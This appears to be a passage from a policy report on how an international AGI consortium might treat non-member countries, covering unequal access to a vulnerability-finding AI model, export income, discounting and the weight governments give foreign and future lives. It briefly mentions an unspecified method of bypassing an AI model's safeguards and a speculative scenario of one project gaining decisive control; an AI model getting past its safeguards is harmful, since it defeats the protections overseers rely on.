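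## Which AI harms would fall mainly on countries outside the consortium?

Even without a disaster, outsiders could end up worse off than members, because AI that works exactly as its owners intend could help members hack, undercut or dominate everyone else. There is no direct evidence of this because no consortium exists, but in 2026 companies and governments had to decide who should get a dangerous model first.

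### Who gets the best cyber defenses

An AI that finds security flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether to fix the flaws or to exploit them. If a consortium's members got such a model first, they could repair their own systems while outsiders still had the same flaws and didn't know it.

The American company Anthropic built a model like this, Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 began giving selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, the program started with about 50 companies, most of them American, and until shortly before June the UK's AI Security Institute was the only known user outside the United States. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

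The Financial Times named 14 of the new countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Together with the United States and the United Kingdom, they include all nine founders of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". Only India among the 14 isn't a rich country, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list was incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to reach many more countries later. But even without a treaty, access went first to roughly the states that would found a consortium.

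The US government had a large say in this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to an earlier, smaller expansion, partly over security and partly over computing capacity. Then, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to turn both models off for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In its view, the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

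Some early testers kept the older preview version, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos, but Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA then learned this was no longer possible.

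*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that a select group of organizations got Mythos back in late June. On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government would lift the controls. The interruption was short, but it showed that one government could cut off close allies in an evening. Most of those allies would be members of the proposed consortiums. If votes in MacAskill's project followed equity, the United States would have 52 percent and could perhaps cut off its allies again.

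Being in the US didn't guarantee access to Mythos. The US Federal Reserve, which had helped warn American banks about the model in April, still lacked it at least three months later, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes other federal agencies that didn't know how to get or use it.

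It is much harder to show that unequal access has already hurt anyone. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites an INTERPOL report based on information from 36 African countries. AI played a part in 55 percent of reported cybercrimes, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. But 72 percent of the countries had scam centers on their territory, and access to a model that finds software flaws would do little to stop people from falling for scams. Better reporting may also explain some of the increase in losses.

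Outsiders also benefited from Glasswing. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and many of the organizations that joined in June maintain software that governments and companies use worldwide. Anyone who uses that software gets the fixes with the next update. However, a hospital with an old system and no technician may never install the update, and attackers can study a fix to work out where the flaw was. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that early access gives defenders a head start, but that they will waste it unless someone also sorts, explains and distributes the fixes. Countries with few security engineers would therefore stay exposed even if the consortium gave them the model.

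A consortium might let outsiders use its AI to defend their systems without giving them the means to attack others. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not give the model other instructions. Poor countries could use a service like this if someone paid for it and helped them install the repairs.

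In one respect, a consortium could leave outsiders worse off than Glasswing did. Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and gave it to a larger group, and Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now decide which defenders get the strongest tools. With two suppliers, a country that one turns down can ask the other. If a consortium banned everyone else from training such models, a country it turned down would have no other supplier.

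The same ban would keep the models away from most criminals. Outsiders' main worries would then be theft of a model and hacking by consortium members. In June, officials from the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was about to "supercharge" offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). All five countries would be founders in MacAskill's proposal. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that Australia's national security agencies were among those getting Mythos Preview. Similar agencies in other member states could use a consortium's models for spying as well as defense.

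### Lost jobs and export income

Many poorer countries earn money by answering phones, processing claims or writing software for companies in richer ones. If AI does this work, those companies save money, the owner of the AI earns a fee, and the poorer country loses an export.

Take a hypothetical call-center worker outside the consortium who earns $6,000 a year and is replaced by a consortium company's AI service that charges $1,000. The client, in a member state, saves $5,000 a year. If the worker finds another job at $4,000, their country loses $2,000 a year, while the members gain the client's $5,000 saving and the $1,000 fee, minus the cost of running the AI. Total world income can therefore rise even when countries outside the consortium lose income.

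The loss isn't certain. AI might instead make such workers productive enough to keep their jobs. Companies might also automate expensive jobs at home before cheaper ones abroad, in which case workers in member countries would lose their jobs first.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, expects the gains from AI to be uneven. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, expects countries in the AI supply chain to be among the first to benefit and considers the risk of falling behind greatest in developing economies, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). This is her informed judgment about where growth will go, but it isn't evidence that incomes in poor countries will fall.

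### What outsiders could gain

Outsiders can benefit from AI they had no part in building. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people before the June order, and a company can offer a finished model to another country for far less than it cost to train. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that many governments are too indebted to pay for an AI industry, but can improve governance and help local businesses use existing tools.

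A consortium's benefits for learning, medicine and science are still hypothetical. AI tutors could help most where schools have too few teachers, provided students had devices and internet access. Drug companies invest little in diseases that mostly affect poor people, because the patients can't pay enough to cover the cost of research. If AI made research much cheaper, more of those drugs would be worth developing, and outsiders could gain more from this than members. Outsiders would still need clinics, nurses and electricity to use the drugs. If a consortium used its best models on aging and cancer first, poor countries would benefit less, at least for some years.

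A small average gain can outweigh the lost export jobs. In the call-center example, suppose one worker in fifty loses $2,000 a year. The country's total income still rises if AI raises the average income of the other forty-nine by about $41 a year. Better advice for farmers or less paperwork for clinics might do that, though the people who lost their jobs would still be worse off unless someone compensated them.

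If outside countries kept affordable access to AI, most could well gain in income, health and education, though less than members would. A small country that earns much of its income from office services could be an exception.

### When falling behind is itself a loss

A farmer who earns 10 percent more is better off even if an American's income doubles. But a state's security depends partly on how strong it is relative to its rivals, so a state that doubles the power of its army while a hostile neighbor's grows tenfold is in more danger than before.

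In an extreme version described by Forethought, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and the project that controls it might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very rapidly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project could then become a world government in practice, even if no one had planned this. Countries outside it might become richer than they are today but have no say in their own laws or borders. The scenario has no data behind it, and Forethought calls the details speculative. It also depends on an intelligence explosion large and fast enough to put the project far ahead of everyone else.

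Even without superintelligence, a country could become subordinate to the consortium in a milder way. If its banks, ministries and schools ran on the consortium's AI, it would find it hard to oppose the consortium on anything important. The United States already treats access as a tool of national security. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the June order as an escalation of that policy, and in November the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centers that offer remote computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). These measures show that a government will restrict access for its own reasons, but nobody has yet shown that a government has used access to a frontier model to force another country to obey it politically.

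Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that India responded to the June order by planning AI infrastructure under its own control. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that such orders discourage foreign buyers from relying on American AI in the long term. A consortium that used its power this openly would therefore lose customers and might create rivals, which gives it some reason for restraint. That reason is weaker if the members control the chips a rival would need.

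Some outsiders could threaten the consortium rather than just look for another supplier. Russia would be a nuclear-armed outsider, and so would China if the consortium left it out. Taiwan, which has chip factories, isn't among MacAskill's nine founders either, but it would find it hard to threaten the United States, on which it depends for protection. Forethought thinks that threats of war or of withholding chip components could force a single leading country to share its models, but would be less likely to work against a consortium. The members would be stronger together, fewer hostile countries would be left outside, and the group could include the whole chip supply chain.

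Most countries cannot make such a threat. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* that middle powers could specialize in one part of the supply chain. This could work for a country with advanced industry, but it offers little to Malawi or Bolivia.

A consortium might still be safer for these countries than one state acting alone. Forethought argues that when several governments share control, the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. That would also better protect outsiders against a single dictator, but it would give them no more influence over what the members agreed on among themselves.

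### Facing a disaster without the best tools

In a pandemic or a long power failure, the first days and weeks matter most, and countries outside the consortium might have to wait for permission to use the strongest models.

Safety rules could lengthen the wait. When Fable 5 came out, it passed some high-risk questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that this would also affect some legitimate security work. Such rules make sense because knowledge that helps stop a virus can also help someone make one. But in an outbreak, a government laboratory outside the consortium might get the restricted version while its counterpart in a member state got the full one. This too is a hypothetical scenario, since no such case is on record.

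Countries that depend on the consortium's AI could also be harmed by suddenly losing it. The June order forced Anthropic to switch off both models abruptly, though its other models kept running, which limited the disruption. If a country had let its engineers go because the consortium's AI ran its water system, a similar order or a cyberattack on the consortium would leave the country less able to cope than if it had never used the AI.

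AI could also make outsiders safer. A country with few epidemiologists and engineers may gain more from a good AI adviser than a country with thousands. Even an older model might make it better prepared for disasters than it is today, although consortium members would pull further ahead. Outsiders would become less safe overall only if the consortium's progress made disasters more likely, or eroded local skills, faster than it improved outsiders' defenses.

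### Which harms would reach the members?

Consortium members have a selfish reason to prevent harm to outsiders if that harm would spread to members too. Some harms are much more likely to spread this way than others.

| Harm to outsiders | Basis for expecting it | How members might feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Data on unequal access, none linking it to damage | Failures in shared banks, payment systems and suppliers |
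| Lost export work | Scenario, with a general warning from the head of the IMF | Lower exports, more migration |
| Subordination | Scenario, with export controls as a mild precedent | War, if a nuclear power resists |
| Weak disaster response | Scenario, with COVID-19 as a partial precedent | Infection, shortages of imported goods |

Finance connects members and outsiders most directly. *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Georgieva said such models "can be used to destroy the financial system" and called for urgent global cooperation on cybersecurity. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world, was among the organizations that joined Glasswing that month. Members have strong reason to protect a network like that, and doing so also benefits outsiders who use it. But members have less reason to protect an outside country's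 rural bank or national tax office that nobody abroad relies on.

Disease also crosses borders, but members with vaccinated populations would suffer less from it. Members might worry about migration too, if job losses or disasters drove people out of non-member countries. Member governments could respond by helping those countries or by closing the border, and closing the border may look cheaper.

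Trade would give the consortium little reason to avoid job losses abroad. If the call-center worker's country spent a fifth of its income on members' goods, its $2,000 loss would reduce members' sales by $400, while members would gain up to $6,000 from the AI.

Consortium members could even benefit from subordinating a country without nuclear weapons or chips. They might get cheaper minerals from it, or its vote at the United Nations. Because these gains would be taken from outsiders, they would leave the world as a whole little or no better off, but self-interested members would count them in full. Members would therefore accept more risk, and the consortium might take a risk that they would otherwise have refused.

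## How much do governments count foreign and future lives when they weigh costs and benefits?

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the consortium's members either ignore outsiders or count them fully. Real governments are probably somewhere in between, and their methods for judging new regulations and public projects give some idea of where. Before a US agency issues a major regulation, its economists normally estimate the costs and benefits in dollars for each future year and compare the totals. The result depends heavily on whether they include harm to foreigners and how much they discount later harms.

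### The American rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the method US agencies use to weigh costs and benefits in a guide called Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents. If a regulation is likely to affect people abroad, the agency reports those effects separately. It can therefore describe deaths in Mexico without adding them to the main total.

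The 2003 version also requires agencies to discount later effects in two separate calculations, one at 3 percent a year and one at 7 percent. The lower rate reflects what the government had been paying on long-term bonds, and the higher one reflects the average pre-tax return on private investment. If a regulation affects later generations, the agency may add a third calculation at a lower but positive rate.

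The Biden administration replaced this version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new version had agencies take a global view in some cases. It gave several reasons, most of which appealed to American interests. For example, harm abroad might affect the United States through trade or instability, and counting that harm might encourage other governments to count harm to Americans in return.

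The revision also dropped the 7 percent discount rate and lowered the default from 3 to 2 percent. To get the 2 percent rate, OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) started with the interest on ten-year government bonds, which averaged 1.7 percent above inflation over the previous 30 years, and added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the rate would fall gradually for later effects, reaching 1.1 percent for those about 140 years away.

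These rules applied to new proposals from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded them and reinstated the 2003 version, according to a later journal article also called *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then returned to the older discount rates in COBRA, a tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air.

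Some economists also criticized the 2023 changes. One of OMB's nine peer reviewers reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the nine thought the draft's changes to discounting and scope were ill-advised. So support for the narrower rules doesn't come only from people who care little about foreigners or the future.

### What is a ton of carbon worth?

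The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, economists model the world's climate and economy with and without the extra ton, estimate the difference in damage for each year, and discount the later damage. Much of that damage occurs outside the United States and decades later, so the estimate is unusually sensitive to both choices in Circular A-4. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) dates federal use of such estimates to 2008.

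The table gives the main official values for a ton emitted in 2020. They are in dollars of slightly different years, so the difference between $50 and $51 is only inflation.

| Administration | Value per ton | Whose losses count | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $50 | The world's | 3% |
| First Trump | $7 | Those inside the United States | 3% |
| First Trump, higher rate | $1 | Those inside the United States | 7% |
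| Biden, from 2021 | $51 | The world's | 3% |
| Biden, from 2023 | $190 | The world's | 2% |
| Second Trump, from May 2025 | No official value | Domestic only, unless the law requires more | 3% and 7% |

The first three rows show the effects of scope and discounting separately. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the first two values in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). Both use the same discount rate and much the same models, so the fall from $50 to $7 comes entirely from leaving out the rest of the world. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent then cut the value to about $1. Each change divided the estimate by roughly seven, and together they removed about 98 percent of it.

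In 2021, the Biden administration reversed both changes, returning the value to $51. Both that figure and the later $190 count losses worldwide, so the increase did not come from a change in scope. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022), which closely matches EPA's approach, estimated $80 a ton with newer models at a 3 percent discount rate and $185 at 2 percent. By those estimates, better models alone would have raised the value by a little over half, and the lower discount rate would then have more than doubled it.

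The $7 figure is probably too low even as a measure of American losses. It includes damage inside US borders but leaves out most of what Americans would lose if climate change made their trading partners poorer or destabilized their allies. Including those losses would raise the figure somewhat, even for a government that counted only its own people. An AI consortium would have to make the same kind of correction for disasters abroad that spread to its members.

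The second Trump administration went further than the first. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), the acting White House regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. Even then, unless the law demands more, they should do the minimum and consider only domestic effects, to "prioritize the interests of the American people". He also told them to stop putting a dollar value on the damage. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

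If a federal appeals court ruled that a statute requires dollar estimates, the agency was to ask the Justice Department about its options for not following the ruling in other cases. In the first half of 2026, the government also repealed a key rule underlying federal climate regulation, according to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026). The repeal leaves agencies with even fewer occasions to count climate damage.

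Clark's reason for not using dollar values could matter more for AI than the preference for Americans. Clark argued that the estimates are so uncertain that they would mislead people when set against "more concrete costs and benefits". But leaving an uncertain harm out of a total has the same effect as counting it as zero. The probability that an advanced AI causes a catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the damage from a ton of carbon. If a consortium followed the same principle, it would count the expected profits and new medicines but leave out the risk of catastrophe, which is the main reason to pause.

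### How discounting shrinks a later loss

If the discount rate is *r*, a harm *t* years from now counts today as

(harm) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The discount rate makes little difference over a few years but an enormous difference over a century. The next table shows the present value of a $1 million harm 100 years from now at the main official rates.

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $1,150 |
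| 3% | $52,000 |
| 1.5% | $226,000 |
| UK standard rate, falling from 3.5% to 2.5% | $51,000 |
| UK rate for health and life, falling from 1.5% to 1.07% | $276,000 |

At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, 868 deaths a hundred years from now count as much as one death today, if the dollar value of a life stays the same. The number is 19 at 3 percent, and between four and five at 1.5 percent.

The last two rows come from the Green Book, the British government's guide to judging its own projects and policies. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) builds the standard discount rate of 3.5 percent from three parts. Half a percentage point is for impatience alone, and one point covers catastrophes and other broad risks that might prevent the benefits from arriving. The remaining 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound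 will do less for them.

The Treasury leaves out the last part of the discount rate when lives or health are at stake, because an extra year of life is worth just as much to a richer person. This lowers the rate to 1.5 percent. A harm in a hundred years counts more than five times as much at this rate as at the higher UK rate.

Both rates fall after 30 years and again after 75, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow that far ahead. Uncertainty lowers the rate because most of the average present value comes from the lower of the possible rates. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, a harm of $1 million in a century is worth either $370,000 or $7,600 today. The average is about $189,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, although the average of the two rates is 3 percent.

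For effects more than 50 years away, the Treasury also asks for a second calculation without the half point for impatience, which raises the value of the $1 million harm from $51,000 to $77,000. It explains this by citing the Stern Review's conclusion that pure impatience can't justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. But since 2018, the government's standard calculations have stopped at 125 years, according to HM Treasury's paper on the terms of its latest review, so they leave out any later effects.

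In October 2026, the British government lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of an independent review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), proposes a rate of 3 percent for the first 30 years, then 2.5 percent, and finally 2.25 percent. At those rates, the harm in a hundred years would be valued at $78,000.

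Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate, starting at 1.5 percent and falling to 0.75 percent, for projects that protect society from severe disasters. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. These measures bring the greatest benefits when people are much poorer than expected and an extra pound is worth most. At these rates, preventing the $1 million harm would be worth $339,000. Safety research that lowered the risk of an AI disaster seems to fit this description, though a department would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate.

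### Discounting and extinction

Discounting affects a decision to press ahead less than one might expect from these numbers. If the consortium launched a system next year that killed everyone soon afterward, a government would discount those deaths very little, even at 7 percent. It would mainly discount the lives that people would have lived in later centuries.

A simple calculation shows how much of the future would remain. Suppose that population would stay constant without a catastrophe, that a year of life is always worth the same, and that 2.5 percent of the people alive now would die each year and be replaced by newborns. At a discount rate *r*, all future years of life together are worth 1/*r* years of the present. The part that belongs to people already alive is worth 1/(*r* + *m*), where *m* is the death rate. The value of everyone else's years, divided by the value of living people's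 years, is then

*m*/*r*

At a discount rate of 3 percent, this ratio is 0.83, so counting all later generations, however long humanity would have lasted, would make extinction less than twice as bad. The ratio is 0.36 at 7 percent and 1.67 at 1.5 percent.

In the running example, the hundred living people would lose 1,000 units from extinction, and we earlier supposed that future people would lose 9,000. Discounting at 3 percent would reduce future people's loss to 833. If success did nothing for future people, the acceptable risk when everyone counts would then be 7 percent, compared with 12 percent for living people alone and 1.4 percent with future people at full weight. Discounting at 7 percent would raise the acceptable risk to 9 percent, and discounting at 1.5 percent would lower it to 5 percent.

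Governments might leave out even the 833 units. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts the deaths and illnesses of people who will be alive in the future, but it has no standard way to count people who are never born. An analyst who followed normal practice could count only eight billion deaths. Whether leaving out the people who are never born is a mistake depends on the arguments about possible people in the earlier section on future generations.

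### Inferring a weight from foreign aid

Cost-benefit rules either leave foreigners out, as the main total under the 2003 Circular does, or count them fully, as the Obama and Biden carbon values did. To find a weight between the two, economists have looked at what governments spend.

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005) made the best-known estimate of how much a government values foreigners' welfare, in *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*. They used the standard economic theory of income tax, in which a government taxes the rich to help the poor until the benefit of greater equality no longer justifies the harm to work incentives. The amount the US government redistributes at home therefore gives some indication of how much it values reducing inequality. If it cared equally about everyone in the world, the same aversion to inequality would lead it to send enormous sums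 to poor countries, where a dollar does far more good. To explain why it sends very little, they had to suppose either that it values the welfare of people in the poorest countries at as little as 1/2,000 of an American's, or that it expects most of the money to be wasted.

A simplified example, with an American who earns $85,000 and a foreigner who earns $850, shows where such a small number comes from. Within the UK, Freeman and Groom recommend counting a one-pound gain about 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. By the same formula, a dollar is worth 316 times as much to the foreigner as to the American. A government that used this formula and still refused to send one more dollar abroad would have to value the foreigner's welfare at less than 1/316 of the American's.

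The exact fraction isn't reliable. If half of each dollar were lost along the way, the limit would double to 1/158. If the government cared less about inequality, so that a dollar's value was inversely proportional to income, the limit would be 1/100. If it cared somewhat more about inequality, the limit could easily be one in several thousand.

The method also assumes that aid budgets reflect a considered judgment about what foreigners are worth. In surveys by the health research group KFF, Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the real share has been around 1 percent. Many may therefore want more aid than the country actually gives, even if they want less than they think it gives. Governments also give aid to win allies or open markets, so the amounts reflect self-interest as well as generosity. And the 1/2,000 figure applies to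 people in the poorest countries, so it doesn't measure how much the United States values a Norwegian or a Brazilian.

The biggest weakness of using aid budgets to predict how a consortium would treat outsiders is that refusing to help someone is different from harming them. Most people would not give a stranger half their income, but they also wouldn't burn down the stranger's house to save the same amount. An AI disaster caused by the consortium's members would be much closer to harming outsiders than to refusing them help. Member governments might therefore give more weight to outsiders' losses than their aid budgets imply, although some might describe the disaster as an accident.

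### The recent aid cuts

Foreign aid has fallen sharply since that estimate. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States was canceling 83 percent of the programs run by USAID, its main aid agency, and the State Department absorbed what was left in July. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. In mid-2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks their aid, projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year.

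Under this method, the implied weight on foreigners falls by a much smaller proportion than aid does. Suppose aid made up 5 percent of the poor foreigner's $850. If the United States ended all of it, the limit in the simple version would move only from 1/316 to about 1/337, because the foreigner would be slightly poorer and a dollar would be worth slightly more to them. This small change does not reflect how much the cuts could matter to someone who depended on aid for medicine.

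The cuts are better evidence of how quickly policy can change. Programs that had continued under several presidents of both parties ended within weeks. A consortium's members could break a promise to share medicines or profits with outsiders almost as easily.

### Valuing foreign lives directly

In *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler found that the US government had no consistent approach to valuing the lives of foreigners. Agencies use a $10 million value of a statistical life for Americans but have no equivalent for foreigners, so the value they give a foreign life is usually implicit and varies from one policy to another. Rowell and Wexler argue that agencies should make these values explicit so that the public can see and dispute them.

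The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the US military generally paid up to $2,500 when its operations killed a civilian in Iraq or Afghanistan. That maximum is 1/4,000 of the $10 million figure. But the military offered the payments to express sympathy and said explicitly that they were not compensation. The amounts don't measure how much it would have spent to avoid the death, and its rules on avoiding civilian casualties sometimes led it to call off valuable strikes.

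Health aid gives a better indication. PEPFAR, the American program against HIV that began in 2003, has cost over $100 billion, and the State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives. That is about $4,000 a life, so the United States will pay at least 1/2,500 as much to save a foreign life as it would to save one of its own citizens. This figure is a minimum, because the government might well have paid more if saving these lives had been more expensive. The estimate from aid budgets is closer to a maximum, since it is based on money that the government chose not to send.

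### Evidence of greater concern

Governments have sometimes given foreign or future people much more weight than this. The global carbon values are the clearest case. For most of the years from 2010 to 2025, US agencies counted a dollar of climate damage in Bangladesh the same as a dollar of damage in Florida, and used the total to justify rules that cost American companies money.

Much of that apparent concern for foreigners may have been strategic. If every country counted only its own climate damage, they would all emit too much and all suffer. A country that counts everyone's losses can ask others to do the same, and the United States, for example, benefits when China cuts its emissions. By the same logic, a consortium would count only the outsiders that could offer to hold back their own dangerous projects in return.

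Counting dollars equally also gives poor people's losses less weight than rich people's. Families in Bangladesh own less property, so a flood that ruins them adds fewer dollars to the total than one that damages a few houses in Florida. The weights that Freeman and Groom recommend within Britain would correct for this if they applied across borders. A dollar lost by someone earning $5,000 would then count about 35 times as much as a dollar lost by someone earning $85,000.

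Rules for nuclear waste provide stronger evidence that governments can care about the distant future. EPA's standards for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada set limits, lasting a million years, on the radiation that a person living nearby could receive. EPA's original limits covered only 10,000 years, but a federal court rejected that period in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow scientific advice and the scientists had recommended a longer one. No ordinary discount rate could justify million-year limits, since at 1.5 percent, the loss of all the world's wealth in 10,000 years would be worth far less than a cent today.

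However, the standard has never cost anyone very much, because the repository never opened. It also protects future Nevadans, so it shows concern for later generations of the same country. EPA set it as a fixed limit, without considering how much safety each extra dollar would buy. A consortium could adopt a similar rule, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe that no expected profit could override, which would protect future people without requiring members to agree on how much those people's lives are worth.

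Treaties are harder to interpret because they can also serve a country's own interests. Rich countries have paid billions of dollars through the Montreal Protocol's fund to help poorer ones stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the United States had enough reason to sign the treaty even if it cared only about its own citizens. In the late 1980s, the EPA estimated that controlling the chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion, and that even acting alone would bring it over $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer.

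Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is much harder to explain by self-interest. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. US foreign aid before the recent cuts was about 0.2 percent of national income. Britain's navy patrolled the African coast, its sugar colonies lost business to rivals that still imported slaves, and its diplomats pressed other governments to sign treaties allowing the navy to search their ships. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign largely to a religious movement that held the balance of power in Parliament. Their explanation suggests that a determined minority of voters can make a government act for outsiders, but they chose the case because it was exceptional.

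### Would a catastrophe be treated like a regulation?

All of this evidence comes from ordinary budgets and regulations or from slow campaigns, and there are reasons to doubt that it predicts how a consortium would handle a dangerous threshold. One reason is that presidents, ministers and security advisers would make the decision, and many of them would be thinking more about rival powers than about expected deaths. The economists who apply Circular A-4 might never see the question, because the executive order that requires US agencies to weigh costs and benefits exempts most military and foreign-affairs rules.

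The standard methods also don't fit the problem. Freeman and Groom warn against using a fixed discount rate for projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy, and they want a separate analysis of how such projects would affect people's welfare. For irreversible losses, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open. A pause keeps options open because a consortium that waits can still launch later. A government that followed this advice would probably be more careful about AI than about an ordinary project such as a motorway.

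Even if it counted only American lives, standard US cost-benefit analysis would require much more caution than governments show. Shulman and Thornley found that it would justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on reducing catastrophic risks, mostly to protect people already alive. If a government neglects a danger to its own citizens that its own methods would justify reducing, the weight it officially gives foreign lives is a poor guide to what it would do to protect them.

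People might also respond differently to a danger on the scale of human extinction. Voters who tolerate small risks from pollution abroad could be horrified by a plan with a 10 percent chance of killing a billion foreigners. But fear can also make governments more selfish, as when rich countries bought up the first COVID-19 vaccines. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on whether the consortium's members feel threatened themselves. They could find it easier to be generous when calmly deciding whether to scale up than during a disaster.

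Routine policy is most useful as a guide to the default, which is that outsiders usually count for little unless someone with authority decides otherwise. A new government can reverse that decision. Between 2016 and 2025, the official US value of a ton of carbon went from about $50 to as little as $1, back to $51, up to $190, and then to no value at all. Climate science changed far too little to explain those swings. An AI project that ran for ten years would probably see similar swings in how much weight its largest member gave to everyone else.

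### Partial weights in the running example

In the example, success gives the ten members 50 units in total and the ninety outsiders 90, while extinction costs them 100 and 900. If members give outsiders a weight of *w*, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them equally, the acceptable risk is

(50 + 90*w*) / (150 + 990*w*)

With a weight of one tenth, this is 59/249, or 24 percent. The table's second column gives the result for other weights. The third column replaces extinction with the earlier disaster in which each member loses only 1 unit and each outsider loses 10. The last column returns to extinction and adds future generations, discounted at 3 percent a year. It gives outsiders' descendants the same weight as outsiders and assumes that success does not benefit anyone's descendants.

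| Weight on outsiders | Extinction | Disaster mostly among outsiders | Extinction, with future people discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 83% | 21% |
| 1/2,000 | 33% | 83% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 32% | 73% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 24% | 37% | 14% |
| 1/4 | 18% | 24% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 15% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 12% | 13% | 7% |

A weight as low as the one inferred from aid budgets makes no visible difference. But members could behave much better while still caring far less about outsiders than about themselves. A weight of one tenth removes almost half of the gap between 33 and 12 percent, and about two-thirds of the gap in the disaster that mostly hits outsiders. The effect is this large because there are nine outsiders for every member, so even a small weight on each adds up.

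If members distinguished between harming outsiders and failing to help them, they might count a tenth of outsiders' losses but none of their gains. They would then accept an extinction risk of up to 21 percent instead of 24. If they felt fully responsible for the losses but still ignored the gains, they would refuse any risk above 5 percent. That limit is below the 12 percent that would be best for living people as a whole, so outsiders would miss out on gambles worth taking.

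The average weight governments give to outsiders can also be misleading if the weight changes from one government to the next. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone stays at 20 percent, and control of the consortium alternates between governments that count outsiders fully and governments that ignore them. A government that counts outsiders fully would pause, but the pause would last only until a government that ignores them took office and went ahead with the launch, and nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone.

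## Have states and joint projects held back when the danger fell on others?

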